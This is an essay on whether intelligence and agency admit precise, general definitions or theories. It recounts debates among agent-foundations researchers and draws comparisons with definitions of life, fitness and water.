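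He knew about AIXI but didn't count brute-force designs as compact theories of intelligence. In his view, such designs describe intelligence about as well as physics describes biology.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied that biologists do have an exact theory of fitness. They can define it as an expected number of descendants and build models with it. Suppose white hares leave 1.1 surviving offspring for every 1.0 that brown hares leave, and the two types start equally common. After 25 generations there will be about eleven white hares for each brown one, since 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. This calculation takes the fitness of each type as given, so it doesn't require knowing how fur affects survival.

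Kosoy also compared a particular mind to the coastline of Africa. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline, but planetary physics can explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. A theory of intelligence would likewise describe the range of possible minds, but it need not give a simple description of the details of the human brain.

Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. For example, the school method for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,024 rows and columns takes about 1.07 billion multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a less obvious method that can do it in about 282 million. Later methods need even fewer for large enough matrices, but they are much more complicated. If intelligence works like this, the best designs for a mind may be too complicated for anyone to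 prove much about them.

Kosoy answered that even if this were so, people could still understand the situation. There might be a short proof that better and better methods exist, each longer than the last. A theory of intelligence could similarly define intelligence and predict how much of it a program can have, given its length and computing power.

This is a good defence of looking for a theory, but her argument that a simple one must exist is weaker. She reasoned that rationality is more fundamental than physics because it consists of the rules people use to find physical theories. But the rules for finding simple theories could be complicated.

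Von Neumann's work is better evidence for Kosoy's side. He found two uses for a machine's description, and living cells turned out to use theirs in the same two ways, even though they are extremely irregular. But this finding didn't show how to build a robust machine, and the mess that worried Ngo matters for that problem.

### What an ideal case can teach

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought that Ngo had misdescribed the disagreement. Demski agreed that rationality is probably more like fitness than momentum. He said that, strictly speaking, an organism has no fitness function, because every individual starts in a slightly different place with different food nearby. Biologists still find the concept very important and don't seem to worry about exactly how real it is. Demski compared people who study the theory of agents to someone telling biologists before Darwin that the similarities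 between animals deserve an explanation.

Ngo replied by distinguishing how something functions from its nature. People can learn that 12 volts across a resistance of 6 ohms drives a current of 2 amps without knowing that the current is a flow of electrons. But knowing the nature of current helps with cases that are puzzling under the simple laws. He now thought MIRI was looking for the nature of intelligence, and he did not object to that aim.

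Ngo objected to studying intelligence by asking what happens as it increases without limit. Einstein learned a lot by imagining objects at extreme speeds, but a biologist would learn little by imagining an organism with infinitely many children. "Perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, and Ngo thought "perfect rationality" might not either. He expected researchers to learn what intelligence is by studying how it works in actual minds.

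Carnot's ideal engine shows that not all theoretical limits deserve distrust. But his limit holds whatever the engine is made of, whereas AIXI is ideal only under the weights it is built to give possible environments. So our current ideal case for intelligence is less general than Carnot's engine.

Demski partly agreed about perfect rationality, but he pointed out that much of the later theory is about limited reasoners. For example, logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them and improves those probabilities over time, though it still needs a huge amount of computing power. He saw the approach as starting with ideal rationality and making it more realistic.

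One commenter noted that research like MIRI's helps only if there is more to learn about ideal agents, if learning it lets people build systems they understand better, and if the results come in time to affect real systems. A true and elegant theory could still fail the last two conditions, and then it would not help a builder.

Ngo has since become more hopeful about general principles. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote that he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve work on AI. This would be a useful general theory if a principle found in firms or parliaments also held inside a single program.

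### Whether agency is like life

Wyeth and commenters on his post returned to the question in 2026, drawing on more recent theory. Wyeth was responding to a claim he often hears from other researchers in the theory of agents, that everyone is "confused about agency". He gave about 65% odds that this is wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and several other fields already describe agents with shared concepts such as probability, and he thought these concepts were probably enough to state most of the ideas people need.

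Wyeth compared agency to life. All known living things carry genetic information, evolve by natural selection and obey the same thermodynamic limits, but they use many different mechanisms. A biologist who can't reduce life to a single formula isn't necessarily confused about it. Wyeth expects agency to be similar, with some shared principles and hard limits but many ways of working.

One commenter replied that "confused" refers to something else. In the standard theory, an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The commenter thinks this theory has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found, just as physicists before Einstein had useful equations for space and time but were still missing something fundamental.

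Wyeth answered that the standard theory works well for ideal agents, but he sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited time and memory. Another participant argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. That is a reasonable test for any such theory, but as Wyeth said, it doesn't show that a clean theory exists.

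The standard theory may not be right even for ideal agents. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. According to this argument, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it had a utility function.

The post *Agency is not a natural kind* objects that this argument assumes the agent can compare every pair of options. Someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, but have no preference between writing and law. If she changes careers only for one she strictly prefers, nobody can lead her from good writer to lawyer to bad writer, so the money pump fails even though she never ranks the two careers. A builder who assumes that any advanced system must have a single ranking of all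 outcomes could therefore mispredict how such systems behave.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another researcher, accepted Wyeth's comparison with life and used it to argue against him. Biologists before Darwin, or before anyone knew how genes regulate each other, lacked concepts they needed and may not have noticed. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist could easily have thought the confusion was over.

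Benson-Tilsen also doubted that irregularity rules out deep understanding. A laptop's operating system has to handle a keyboard, a screen, wifi and several kinds of memory, so it can't be simple. But its source code, with its layers and well-chosen algorithms, is far easier to understand than the machine instructions compiled from it. Minds might have something like source code that nobody has found, though evolution or training may not have produced any.

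Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen also disagreed about how general a builder's understanding has to be. Wyeth thought that designing one thing that works predictably is often easier than checking an arbitrary one. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, supports him. It shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, apart from trivial properties that all programs have or none do. So if optimisers are defined by what they do, Filan's hope of recognising one from its source code can't succeed for every program. Programmers can still write particular programs that they know how to verify. Benson-Tilsen granted that people need only one mind that works, but doubted that anyone could design it without understanding minds somewhat more generally.

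### Sorting agents without a definition

One participant said that a precise definition of an agent is probably neither possible nor necessary for AI safety, and thought of agents as a cluster of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. Another participant then asked the first to classify a list of possible agents, and the first answered.

The answers were that a steered rocket, a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog and the company Amazon are agents, that a thermostat is a very weak agent or not one at all, and that evolution is not an agent. According to the same answers, thinking in terms of agents is sometimes useful for the United Kingdom, but almost never for all of humanity over the last thousand years.

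Many people would agree with most of this list, so the cluster is good enough for conversation, but it does not explain the answers. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a process that reshapes its products when their effects change can be part of an agent, so the confident "no" for evolution is hard to justify. A rocket guided by a fixed formula gets a firmer "yes" than a thermostat, even though both compare a measurement with a target and correct the difference.

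A nuclear engineer can design a power plant and know how much energy it will produce, how much radiation it will emit and how it might fail. One engineering-minded reader wanted the same kind of knowledge about agents. A list of examples doesn't provide it, and a perfect definition of "agent" wouldn't either unless it came with a theory that predicts what agents do.

### Realists and pluralists about intelligence

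Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about whether intelligence is a single capacity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a scale with realism at one end and pluralism at the other. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that science can discover and that different systems possess in different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each suited to its own surroundings, and that it makes no sense to rank a dolphin against a chatbot.

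Realists and pluralists can interpret the same data differently. When larger language models improve smoothly on many tasks, a realist sees progress toward general intelligence, while a pluralist sees improvement on particular tests. When a model fails, the realist suspects an engineering problem, while the pluralist suspects a basic mismatch. Oldenburg and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's puzzles as realist because both combine results from many tasks into one score.

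Oldenburg and colleagues' best example for the pluralists is the desert ant, which lives on featureless ground and finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has walked. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 north, its nest is 50 metres away in a straight line. In a forest, where obstacles block straight lines, an animal would do better to remember landmarks. They conclude that either there is no best method overall or the best method depends on the surroundings, and that both options are bad for realists.

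A realist could accept the second option, which Legg and Hutter's measure already allows for. The ant example still reveals a problem, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give deserts compared with forests.

In the paper, realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, finding a good route when information is uncertain. Pluralists answer that the "problem" exists only in the researcher's interpretation, and that the ant is just following chemical gradients. The gradient explanation doesn't fit the example, in which the ant is supposed to calculate its way home from distances and directions. When experimenters move such an ant, it walks the course that would have taken it home from the old spot, so something in the ant evidently keeps track of where home is, whatever we call the problem.

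Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If a creature counts as intelligent whenever its way of dealing with its surroundings works, then every surviving species is intelligent, as are all of Crosby and Shevlin's "resilient idiots", and calling a species intelligent is uninformative.

This disagreement affects whether a builder should make one general system or several specialised ones, and whether she should report one score or a separate score for each kind of task. She doesn't need to settle it in advance, because she can train a system on one kind of task and see how much it improves at others. Improvement across many kinds of task would favour the realists for systems of that type, but not necessarily for others, such as ants.

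### What enables a mind and what makes it one

The doubts so far have been about how exact or general an answer can be. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, think that people have confused *enabling* explanations, which describe the machinery that lets something do what it does, with *constitutive* explanations, which describe what doing it consists in, or what makes the thing a mind at all.

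If biologists knew every molecule in *E. coli* and could predict each tumble, they would have a complete enabling explanation of how it reaches food. Someone could still ask what makes reaching the food a success for the bacterium rather than just something that happens to it. Words like "success", "mistake" and "function" imply a standard for how things ought to go, which a description of the chemistry doesn't supply. For example, a faulty thermostat that heats a house in July obeys the same laws of physics as one that works.

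Some philosophers argue that any definition in purely causal terms either assumes a standard of success without saying so or can't tell failure from any other behaviour. Barandiaran and his co-authors try to avoid this problem by defining success as self-maintenance, but a critic will ask why staying in existence should count as success. One reply is that a bacterium that didn't maintain itself would stop existing. But a snowflake also stops existing when it melts, and we don't normally call that a failure.

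The dilemma is serious for someone who wants to know what minds ultimately are, but less so for an engineer, who is given a standard to meet. If a customer wants the room at 20°C, a room at 10°C is a failure, and the engineer doesn't have to derive that from physics. Holders of this view generally agree that it doesn't hinder neuroscience or AI. They think people will build minds by learning more about the machinery, and could even build a reliable detector of agents, without learning what makes something an agent.

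A related argument does threaten the idea of an engineering definition. On this view, we can justifiably call something intelligent only because it resembles us in some way, so an intelligence with no resemblance to ours makes no sense. Levin's example of regrowing limbs suggests that very little resemblance is enough. The limbs share almost nothing with a person except the ability to reach the same result by different routes. If that ability is enough, a builder can define and test it without mentioning people again.

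### Definitions tied to human details

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts that learning, adapting to complex situations or handling abstract representations is enough to define intelligence. He argues in *A New Kind of Science* that systems nobody would call intelligent can do all three. A stream that carves a channel into rock has a kind of memory, because the channel lasts and directs later water. A fluid flowing around an obstacle adapts in a way, by settling into a pattern that wastes as little energy as possible. And any computation turns its input into what could be called an abstract representation. Wolfram guesses that a workable definition of intelligence will always depend on rather specific details of human intelligence. He thinks the same is true of life, which people once attributed to almost anything that moved by itself and responded to stimuli.

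The examples show that each ability, described loosely, is too common to define intelligence, but they don't rule out defining it by degree. A stream has a memory of only one thing, which affects it in only one way, so it would do badly in most of Legg and Hutter's environments. Their formula contains nothing specific to humans, but it needs weights for the environments, and the tests people can run depend on human details. ARC-AGI-3, for example, sets its scoring scale by human players' performance.

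If Wolfram is right, a builder can continue her project, but she should describe it as building something with particular human abilities that her customers value. She could list and measure those abilities, but she would have no reason to expect the same list to help her judge a bacterium or a machine from another civilisation.

### Water before chemistry

In 2002 the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argued that people who define life today are like people who tried to define water before they knew about molecules. Someone in the Middle Ages could describe water as wet, clear, drinkable and able to dissolve many things. That list can't settle hard cases such as muddy water, which isn't clear, or nitric acid, which alchemists called *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". People needed a theory of matter, not more thought about the word, to discover that water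 is H₂O, and they could then define it easily.

Cleland and Chyba concluded that biologists need a general theory of life before they can define it well. Such a theory is hard to develop because all the life we know of descends from a common ancestor. That leaves us with one example, and as with the human mind, we can't tell from one example which features are essential.

Comparing life to water assumes that life has a hidden nature for a theory to discover. The word "life" might instead be like "weed", which means a plant that gardeners don't want. No advance in botany will explain what makes a plant a weed, because that depends on the gardeners. Nobody can tell in advance which comparison is right.

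Builders can help find out whether a precise and general concept exists. Temperature also had a hidden nature, and people needed rough thermometers to reach the theory. Similarly, a self-copying program or a stripped-down cell gives biologists something to compare with natural organisms, even if its makers' definition of life is wrong. Cleland and Chyba's warning applies more to a space agency, whose detector might overlook life on another planet that doesn't fit the definition.

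In 2012 the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that trying to define life is either impossible or pointless. No strict definition will match the everyday concept, he argued, because psychologists have found that people rarely sort things by strict conditions and instead compare them with typical examples. As for scientific concepts, evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists, astrobiologists and artificial life researchers each have their own, suited to their own work, and nothing makes one of them the real definition.

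The survey by Bender and colleagues fits the scientific half of this argument, since the experts' definitions fell into several distinct groups. Machery's conclusion would fail if a single theory covered all the disciplines, as chemistry did for water. Until then, his argument rules out one definition for everybody but leaves each discipline free to use a precise one. Von Neumann needed a machine that could build a copy of itself and Hutchison's group needed cells that would grow in a dish, so neither would have gained anything from the other's definition.
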